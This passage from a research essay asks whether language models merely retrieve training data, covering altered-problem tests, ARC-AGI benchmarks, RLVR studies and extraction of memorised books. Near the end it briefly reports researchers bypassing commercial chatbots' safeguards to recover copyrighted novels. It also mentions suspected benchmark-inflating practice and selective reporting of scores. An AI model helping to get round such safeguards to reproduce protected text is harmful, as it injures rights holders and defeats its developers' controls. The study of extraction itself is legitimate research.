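and r = 1 − (altered accuracy ÷ original accuracy). For the planning tasks, r is 1 for GPT-4.1, about 0.26 for GPT-5 and about 0.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A partial drop therefore implies some reliance on familiarity, but it also implies that most of the correct answers came from something that carried over.

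This rough estimate will be too high if the alteration makes the problem itself harder, and too low if the altered form was in the model's training data. The value of r can also vary for the same model. When GPT-4 added step by step in base 9, r was about 0.61, but with 16 worked examples it was about 0.12. The model's parameters were the same both times, so 0.61 can't measure the limit of what it could do.

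People also do worse when a problem is put in unfamiliar terms. In a 1982 experiment, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they needed to turn over to check a rule. About three-quarters chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age and the cards represented drinkers, but almost none did when a logically identical rule was about letters and numbers. Few psychologists would conclude that the students could only repeat memorised answers. A drop in a model's accuracy on altered problems therefore does not show that it lacks an ability people have, unless people solve the same problems well.

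Few of the tests on language models compare them with people. Wu and colleagues suggested that people could adapt to their altered tasks given enough time, but did not test anyone. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested both people and models on analogies between strings of letters. A typical question asks what happens to "i j k l" if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". They then shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order to the solver. People continued to do well, while GPT-4 and two earlier models, all of which predate reasoning models, got much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 reached about human level when it could run code to count positions in the shuffled alphabet, so it may have been bad at counting rather than at analogy.

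### Apple's long puzzles

In June 2025 another Apple team published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on four puzzles, making each one steadily larger while keeping its rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The other puzzles were a checker-jumping game, Blocksworld, and a river crossing in which pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

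Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both failed completely. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct algorithm didn't help. One model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. The team suggested that the models had seldom seen larger river crossings because they are rare on the web, which would support the retrieval claim.

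*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers another explanation. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, so a long solution is tedious but not difficult, whereas a puzzle with a short solution may require a search among many possible moves. The *Comment* also describes a preliminary test in which several models were asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle and wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. That result is weak evidence against the claim that models retrieve memorised solutions, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

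Critics also noticed that some of the river crossings had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can never get six or more pairs across. The Apple team replied that this did not affect its main finding, because the models had already failed with three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models easily solved crossings with more than 100 pairs once the puzzles were solvable. Crossings that large need a boat for at least four people, and one repeated pattern of trips then works for any number of pairs, so the larger puzzle is in a sense easier. The same study found that models still struggled with about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi even when they gave their moves in stages, so the limit on answer length doesn't explain every failure.

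The Apple results are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably. They are weaker evidence about whether the models relied on recall. The team also did not compare the models with people, most of whom would probably make a mistake if they tried to write out 1,023 moves. Later models have gone well past the lengths at which those models failed. In the planning test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a task about operating a lift.

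### Puzzles designed to defeat memorisation

People can always dispute how much of the original remains in an altered problem. Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles has its own rule, which avoids this dispute, and the foundation keeps the puzzles used for official scores private. After o3 did well on the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024, the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The new set uses the same coloured grids, but its rules have several steps or depend on context. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with half a minute for ARC-AGI-1.

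In May 2025 the best language models solved 3.0% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% late that year. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's results table.

Models that could only adapt stored answers should have failed on secret puzzles with new rules, but the foundation gives a reason for caution. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt contained grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. But the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working, which matches the colour code used in ARC puzzles. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. A developer could also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers by program, and train on the working that led to correct ones. The secret puzzles would then be similar to some of the training data.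 Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened, perhaps by accident, but they can't tell how much it raised the scores.

The colour code proves that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the rules of the secret puzzles. People also benefit from practising on sample puzzles before an intelligence test. But practice on the model's scale undermines the test, which was meant to measure how well a system handles something it has not prepared for.

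The foundation's response was ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones. For each level a model completes, the score depends on the number of actions it took (a) and the number a typical successful human player took (h):

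level score = (min(1.15, h / a))²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get that score by completing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game in thirteen. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two models released that spring. Scores rose steeply over the next few months.

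| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% (Standard harness) |

GPT-5.6's two scores support the foundation's suspicion about the older format. A model with a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules might be expected to score more than 7.78% on the games. However, the games also require exploration and memory over hundreds of moves, so the difference between the scores can't be attributed to practice on grid puzzles alone.

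### The dispute over harnesses

To play a game, a model needs a harness, a program that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. At launch, the foundation used one minimal harness for every model, which carried over only the model's visible replies from turn to turn. It had good reason to distrust more elaborate harnesses, because a high score could owe much to the intelligence of the researchers who built them. One such harness, designed with some of the public games in mind, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game.

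OpenAI gave a different reason for calling the minimal harness unfair to its models. The models do much of their working in hidden text, which the harness discarded after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the hidden working and let the model condense long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that a harness containing knowledge of the benchmark was off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were fair.

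The foundation now reports both kinds of result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives Astra 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model chooses which notes to carry forward, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI quoted only the higher figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and claimed that the model "saturates" the test. Many reports then compared 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake in its own coverage. The harness matters a great deal, since Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

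The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Neither harness supplies strategies for the games, so anyone making the retrieval claim has to explain both scores. By November 2026, ARC Prize's table listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, although it does not give the harness for each score.

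The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes them all. Comparing the number of actions is more informative. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after models learned to finish the games.

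Someone who holds the retrieval claim can still argue that Astra had practised on thousands of similar games. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so outsiders can't rule this out, and the foundation had warned in *ARC-AGI-3* that developers might generate lookalikes. Such practice could have taught the model general habits, such as testing each control first and looking for a goal, but not the rules of a private game, which Astra worked out as it played and wrote down in its own shorthand. The scoring, however, counts only actions taken in the game itself. If Astra did practise on lookalikes, its efficiency score leaves out most of the experience it needed, which Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence would include.

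## The view that predicting text forces a model to learn general rules

Many of the people who built today's language models have a theoretical reason for rejecting the retrieval claim. They think recalling stored text is a poor way to predict new text, so training pushes a network towards the rules that produced that text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of this argument in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. His example, transcribed in Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces who committed the crime. The next word is the criminal's name, and Sutskever argues that the better a network predicts it, the better it has understood the book.

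He calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a good predictor has to represent whatever produced the text. He mentions an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small recurrent network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit in the network that tracked whether a review was favourable.

Geoffrey Hinton makes the same argument. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he accepts that chatbots are "just trying to predict the next word" but says that doing this very accurately takes real intelligence. He tested GPT-4 with a riddle he wrote. Some rooms are white, some are blue and some are yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that he should repaint only the blue rooms. According to R&D World, Hinton also says that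 language models are the best available theory of how people understand language.

Both men are describing very accurate prediction, but a network can predict fairly well using simpler methods. It could name the culprit on the last page more often than chance by picking a prominent character nobody has accused yet. If the novel is famous, the network may have trained on a plot summary. A correct name is good evidence of understanding only if the novel is new and such guesses would fail.

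In another 2023 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether a system that learns to predict people could ever surpass them. Sutskever answered that it might work out what an imaginary person of far greater ability would do. This is speculative. A firmer reason to doubt that human ability sets the limit is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author who multiplies 131 by 137 can easily write "17,947 = 131 × 137", but a network that predicts this line from left to right has to factorise 17,947. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made this point in 2023 with a similar example. However, training a network on a hard task doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do it.

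### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's argument also has a mathematical form. The first section measured the training penalty with natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the average penalty, or loss, over a text of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(w₁) + log₂ P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log₂ P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

L is also the number of binary digits per token needed to send the text from one computer to another running the same model. If the model gives each of four continuations a probability of 1/4, two digits (00, 01, 10 or 11) are enough to identify the one that came next, and −log₂ 1/4 = 2. A continuation with a probability of 1/2 needs one digit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 needs ten. Arithmetic coding handles probabilities that are not powers of 1/2, and it uses at most about two digits more than n × L for the whole text. The receiving computer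 can decode the message because it calculates the same probabilities.

Lowering the loss is therefore the same as compressing the text. The smoothed table of word runs in the first section had a perplexity of 67.6, or 6.1 bits per word. The 2016 network had a perplexity of 30, or 4.9 bits per word, so it could encode the same text in about a fifth less space.

The receiver can't decode anything without the model, so a fair count includes the model's size:

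total length = size of the model + n × L

A general rule adds a little to the first term and can greatly reduce the second. Storing the individual cases also reduces the second term, but it adds much more to the first.

Addition is a good example. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs to add. The answers run from 200 to 1,998, so each one fits in 11 bits. A table of all the answers in a fixed order takes 8.91 million bits, or about 1.1 megabytes.

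The carrying procedure described in the previous section is far smaller. It needs a table of the results of adding any two digits, with or without a carry, which has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Each entry takes five bits, four for the digit to write and one for the carry, so the table takes 1,000 bits. A program that applies the table column by column might take 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, which brings the total to 2,600 bits. Suppose that a system has one million bits available for addition.

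| | Table of answers | Addition procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Size when complete | 8,910,000 bits | about 2,600 bits |
| Three-digit sums it can answer within the budget | 90,909 (11%) | 810,000 (100%) |
| Budget left over | none | about 997,400 bits |
| Size for all sums of two five-digit numbers | 146 billion bits | almost unchanged |

The system with the procedure can use the remaining space for facts that no rule predicts, such as telephone numbers.

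This shows that the rule takes less space than the table, but not that training will find it. Ordinary pretraining lowers L for a network of fixed size and doesn't penalize the network for the space it uses. Given the measured storage capacities in the next section, a model with a billion parameters could hold the three-digit table in well under 1% of its space. The need to save space comes from longer sums and everything else in the training text. Some short rules are also practically impossible to learn from examples. A short program can print the digits of π, but nobody expects a network to discover that program by reading the digits.

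### Shortcuts, rare cases and partial rules

Shortcuts also lower the loss. A network that treats "but five of them" as a cue to subtract, as some models did in the kiwi problem, can predict school word problems better without learning when subtraction makes sense. Defenders of the compression argument can reply that the shortcut raises the loss whenever it fails, so further training can still lower the loss by replacing it. But if the cue is right 95% of the time, replacing it would lower the loss only a little.

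Rare cases, such as the detective novel, are a bigger problem. If there are six equally likely suspects, solving the mystery saves log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, on one token. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that lowers the average loss by 0.000026 bits per token. The model would probably save more by learning how often the author writes "said".

An experiment on images suggests that networks do have trouble learning rare cases. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others. In one setting, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. The more uneven the mix of digits in the first stage of training, the longer the networks took to learn the rare ones in a second stage.

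The best answer to this objection is that a rule improves predictions in every case it covers. Any one three-digit sum is rare, but the procedure for adding helps to predict bills, ages and election results. Similarly, following clues helps to predict court reports as well as detective novels. If this view is right, a network should learn common operations well and obscure ones badly. This fits the finding that GPT-4 does arithmetic more accurately in base 8 and base 16 than in base 9 or base 11.

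A network might also learn several partial rules. Suppose it adds the hundreds digits to estimate the size of an answer and the units digits to get its last digit, but ignores the tens. Without any rule, the sum of two random three-digit numbers carries about 10.5 bits of uncertainty. The two partial rules cut this to about 4.0 bits, but the network's best guess would still be right only about one time in ten. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to such a sum, learning the rest of the procedure would lower the average loss by only 0.0004 bits per token.

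A low average loss doesn't show that a model has learned a complete rule, even for addition. To find out, researchers have to test the model's answers or look inside it. By looking inside models, they have found circuits that carry out addition, which a later section describes.

### The case built on behaviour

The best-known early argument based on how models behave is in the 2023 "Sparks" paper by Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues, then at Microsoft. They had early access to GPT-4 and gave it unusual tasks, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. They then removed the horn from the code for one such drawing and asked GPT-4 to put it back. It put the horn on the head, so it had apparently worked out which shapes made up the head. The team concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence.

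These tests were informal, and outsiders could not check what the training data contained. GPT-4's later failures on altered problems also show that its abilities were uneven. By the 2025 debate with Bender, Bubeck was describing understanding as a continuum and the models as both parrot and spark, according to the Computer History Museum.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, made a stronger claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They conclude that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their reason for relying on behaviour, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we judge other people's understanding from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads.

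Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The second tier is expert performance, including gold-medal scores at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would disqualify almost everyone.

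They take the parrot objection to be that models only recombine patterns from their training data and therefore must fail on truly new problems. This claim can be tested, and success on new olympiad problems counts against it. Their standard also rules out a common reply, in which a critic accepts those results but then asks for a discovery on the scale of relativity. But their answer works only against this version of the objection. Bender's version concerns meaning, and she never said that a system without access to meaning must fail every new problem.

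Chen and colleagues also reply to the complaint that models need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year. That is a fair defence of the models' skill, but it would not satisfy Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objected that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers designed language models to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. He thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand.

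The problem with his argument is that "optimised to predict tokens" describes how a network got its parameters, not what it computes with them. The description is equally true of a network that contains the table of 810,000 answers and one that contains the carrying procedure. Hinton told CBS News that designing the learning algorithm was a bit like designing the principle of evolution. A biologist can know how natural selection works without knowing how an eye works, or whether the animal understands what it sees. Vannacci asks for evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond its known mechanism, but no machine could provide it, since any machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism.

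The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection in a comment on Daily Nous. He points out that a large enough look-up table could carry on a perfect typed conversation without being intelligent. Intelligence therefore can't consist of good behaviour, and it matters how a system produces its answers. When people object that such a table would not fit in the universe, he replies that the example makes a conceptual point.

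Maudlin is right about the concept, but the table's size matters in judging what a real system is doing. A table and a procedure give the same answers to all 810,000 sums, so no test on those sums could tell them apart. But if a system has room for only 90,909 answers and gets every sum right, it can't be using the full table, though it could be using a mix of rules and stored cases. Maudlin himself says that a judgement about intelligence should take in all the available information, and the size of the model is part of that information.

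In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that success on benchmarks doesn't by itself establish general intelligence, because each benchmark measures particular abilities under controlled conditions. This is a reasonable objection to inferring general intelligence from many tests, but it is weaker against the narrower conclusion that a model did not retrieve its answers to new problems.

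Readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued over whether models only interpolate, that is, fill in gaps between training examples. One thought there were strong theoretical reasons to believe this, but added that most human thinking, including science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the idea is hard to apply, because a network represents text with so many numbers that almost any new input lies outside the range of its training examples in some respect. On that definition, nearly everything a model does with new text is extrapolation, so someone who says that models only interpolate needs to explain what would count as going further.

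### Training on answers that a program can check

The phrase "trained to imitate text" describes pretraining fairly well. It is less accurate for post-training with human ratings, though Sutskever said in 2023 that this stage teaches a network how to behave and doesn't give it new knowledge. It is much less accurate for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a main method for training reasoning models.

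In RLVR, the model writes several attempts at a problem, often eight. A program gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. One common version of the method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If one attempt in eight is correct, that attempt scores about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempt more probable and the failed ones less probable. The model has no reference text to match, so it could learn working that nobody has ever written, provided it leads to the right answer.

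Still, the attempts come from a network that first learned from human text. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR in this form can reinforce only what the model already gets right at least occasionally.

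### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

*Nature*'s correspondents argued about pretrained and post-trained models together, but machine learning researchers have tried to separate the two. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one camp that thinks RLVR amplifies abilities the model already has and another that thinks it creates new ones. The dispute took its present form with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR, giving each model either one attempt at a problem or many. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

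pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before RLVR. After RLVR, it might solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other. Its average success rate would rise from 5% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but fall from nearly 100% to 50% with 256 attempts per problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve. They gave a high probability to the trained models' working too, although that check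 covered only two problems.

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. Even random guessing would solve about 23% of AIME problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's working on some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 difficult school problems that the original model had answered correctly, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. The coding results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

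They concluded that RLVR, as researchers then practised it, made models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason. If the original models' solutions were genuine, this is evidence against "regurgitation", though some people may read it as support, because those models had learned mostly from predicting text and could sometimes reason correctly through hard problems. The main doubt is contamination, since the Qwen2.5 models used in many of the tests came out months after the 2024 AIME and may have trained on its solutions.

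In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replied that a model can gain new abilities even while its score over many attempts falls. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's attempts more alike and so lower its score on other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the one-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

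They also tracked the problems that the original model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Part of the gain could be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. In a more convincing second experiment, the team trained only on problems with no observed success, and the 256-attempt score rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Their method gives failed attempts a reward of −1, which may be why the model could learn from problems it had never solved.

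Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding help from a teacher. In each round, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on only about 20 worked solutions to them, and then applied RLVR. After three rounds, the average 256-attempt score was 9.8 percentage points above the original models', whereas ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. This is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone adds abilities, because Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's worked solutions extends what a model can solve.

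Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two camps. In their experiments, training on hard problems extended what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. These losses can cancel the gains in mathematics, where the original model is already good, but the gains show in unfamiliar subjects, where it has little to forget. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect depends on how close a task is to the limit of the model's ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a shallower change, in which RLVR affected which outputs a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

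Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), experiments suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but it remains unclear whether they can learn completely new ones. For example, a model that already knew single-digit multiplication and column addition could learn long multiplication by combining them. Researchers might disagree about whether that is a new ability or a better use of old ones, but the model could then multiply numbers whose product it had never seen. The experiments by Yue, Cai and Chen and Zheng's teams used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result.

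## How much training text models store and can reproduce

Training leaves some of the training text stored in a model's parameters. Researchers have recovered people's contact details, news articles and nearly complete novels from models. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that models only repeat their training data, but its strength depends on how researchers decide that a passage came from the model's memory.

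### Three measures of memorisation

The loosest measure counts a passage as extractable if any prompt gets the model to output it, but Morris and colleagues point out that a model can be made to output almost anything. A chatbot that repeats a sentence on request has copied it from the prompt, and the sentence may never have been in its training data. Short matches can also be coincidences. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "two cups on the table", which many people must have written. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

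A stricter test is whether a model can complete a passage when given the opening. Researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether its most probable continuation exactly matches the other 50. This test misses passages that a model reproduces only on some attempts, which matters because chatbots usually pick their words by sampling.

The third measure is the probability p that the model continues the passage word for word, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the last 50 tokens. Researchers can calculate p without drawing any samples. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as memorised if p is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the correct token a probability of about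 87% on average, 50 times in a row. If it gave each correct token a probability of 10%, it would produce the right continuation about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

To check that their threshold excludes lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. The only passages that met the threshold were standard copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places. In one new novel, the most probable of about 62,000 other passages had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

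### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the first large study of this kind. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, selected 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 contained training text. This text included news headlines, software licences, and the names and contact details of real people. Some passages came from a single training document. The team checked only a small part of the output, so 604 is a minimum. They chose the 1,800 samples because they looked suspicious, so the proportion that contained training text, about a third, doesn't apply to GPT-2's output as a whole.

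In a 2022 study, Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured what makes memorisation more likely. They used models whose training text was public, with up to six billion parameters, and found three patterns.

- **Model size.** A model ten times larger could complete about 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Repetition.** Models completed passages more often the more copies the training text contained. Each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same amount.
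- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when given 450.

These percentages are high because the team deliberately included many repeated passages. The largest model could complete only about 1% of a random sample of the training text. Longer prompts make stored text easier to extract but don't increase how much a model stores, so any test with short prompts will miss some of it.

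Developers often duplicate text by accident when they collect it from the web. In 2021 Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection. Models they trained after removing duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Removing exact duplicates does not fully prevent memorisation, because models can also piece a passage together from several similar versions of it, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains.

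Later work has mostly confirmed that larger models memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found the same pattern, but the rate differed a lot between model families, and more capable models did not always have higher rates. Training choices evidently matter as well. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that a lot of the memorisation in a model with one billion parameters happened early in training, so it does not come only from training for too long.

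ChatGPT at first seemed to be an exception, because it rarely reproduced the rest of a training passage when researchers gave it the opening. But in 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 different training passages from the version based on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they checked the model's output against several terabytes of web text, looking for matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was over 4,000 characters, and the team estimated that spending more would recover about a gigabyte. Post-training had made ChatGPT much less likely to recite its training data, but had not removed that data from its parameters.

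### Whole books

An average over millions of random passages gives little information about any particular book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 200 books individually on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In each book, they tested a new 100-token passage about every ten characters. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several companies had used for training. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

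The table shows how much three models could reproduce of two of these books, in pieces of 50 tokens. All three models were trained on both books. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Share with p of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
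| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

A model does not memorise a book just because the book is in its training data. For most of the 200 books, as for *Sandman Slim*, less than 2% of the text could be recovered even from Llama 3.1 70B. That model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The most likely reason is that people quote and repost popular books all over the web, so the training data contains their text many times. The passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that models from different companies had memorised were famous ones with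 many copies online.

Repetition can't explain everything, because models of similar size can reproduce different amounts of the same book. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was recoverable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% to 6% from comparable models by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those companies may not have trained their models on the whole book.

The figures also depend on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of the original, and nearly 80% when given 800. For other books, longer prompts made little difference.

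Reproducing a book in pieces requires already having the book, because each prompt is taken from it. But when Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it generated almost the entire 304-page book by continuing from its own output. Their program also supplied the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". Neither chance nor general knowledge of English could produce this, so the copying claim is true for this book and this model.

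### Books from commercial models

Companies train their chatbots not to recite copyrighted books, and may also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that nearly matched the original and came in the right order. These were their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

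| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok produced the text when simply asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue past the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its refusals more than how much it memorized. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking.

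*Harry Potter* was again an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Most attempts on the books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, but Claude reproduced over 94% of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results don't show how much their replacements would reproduce.

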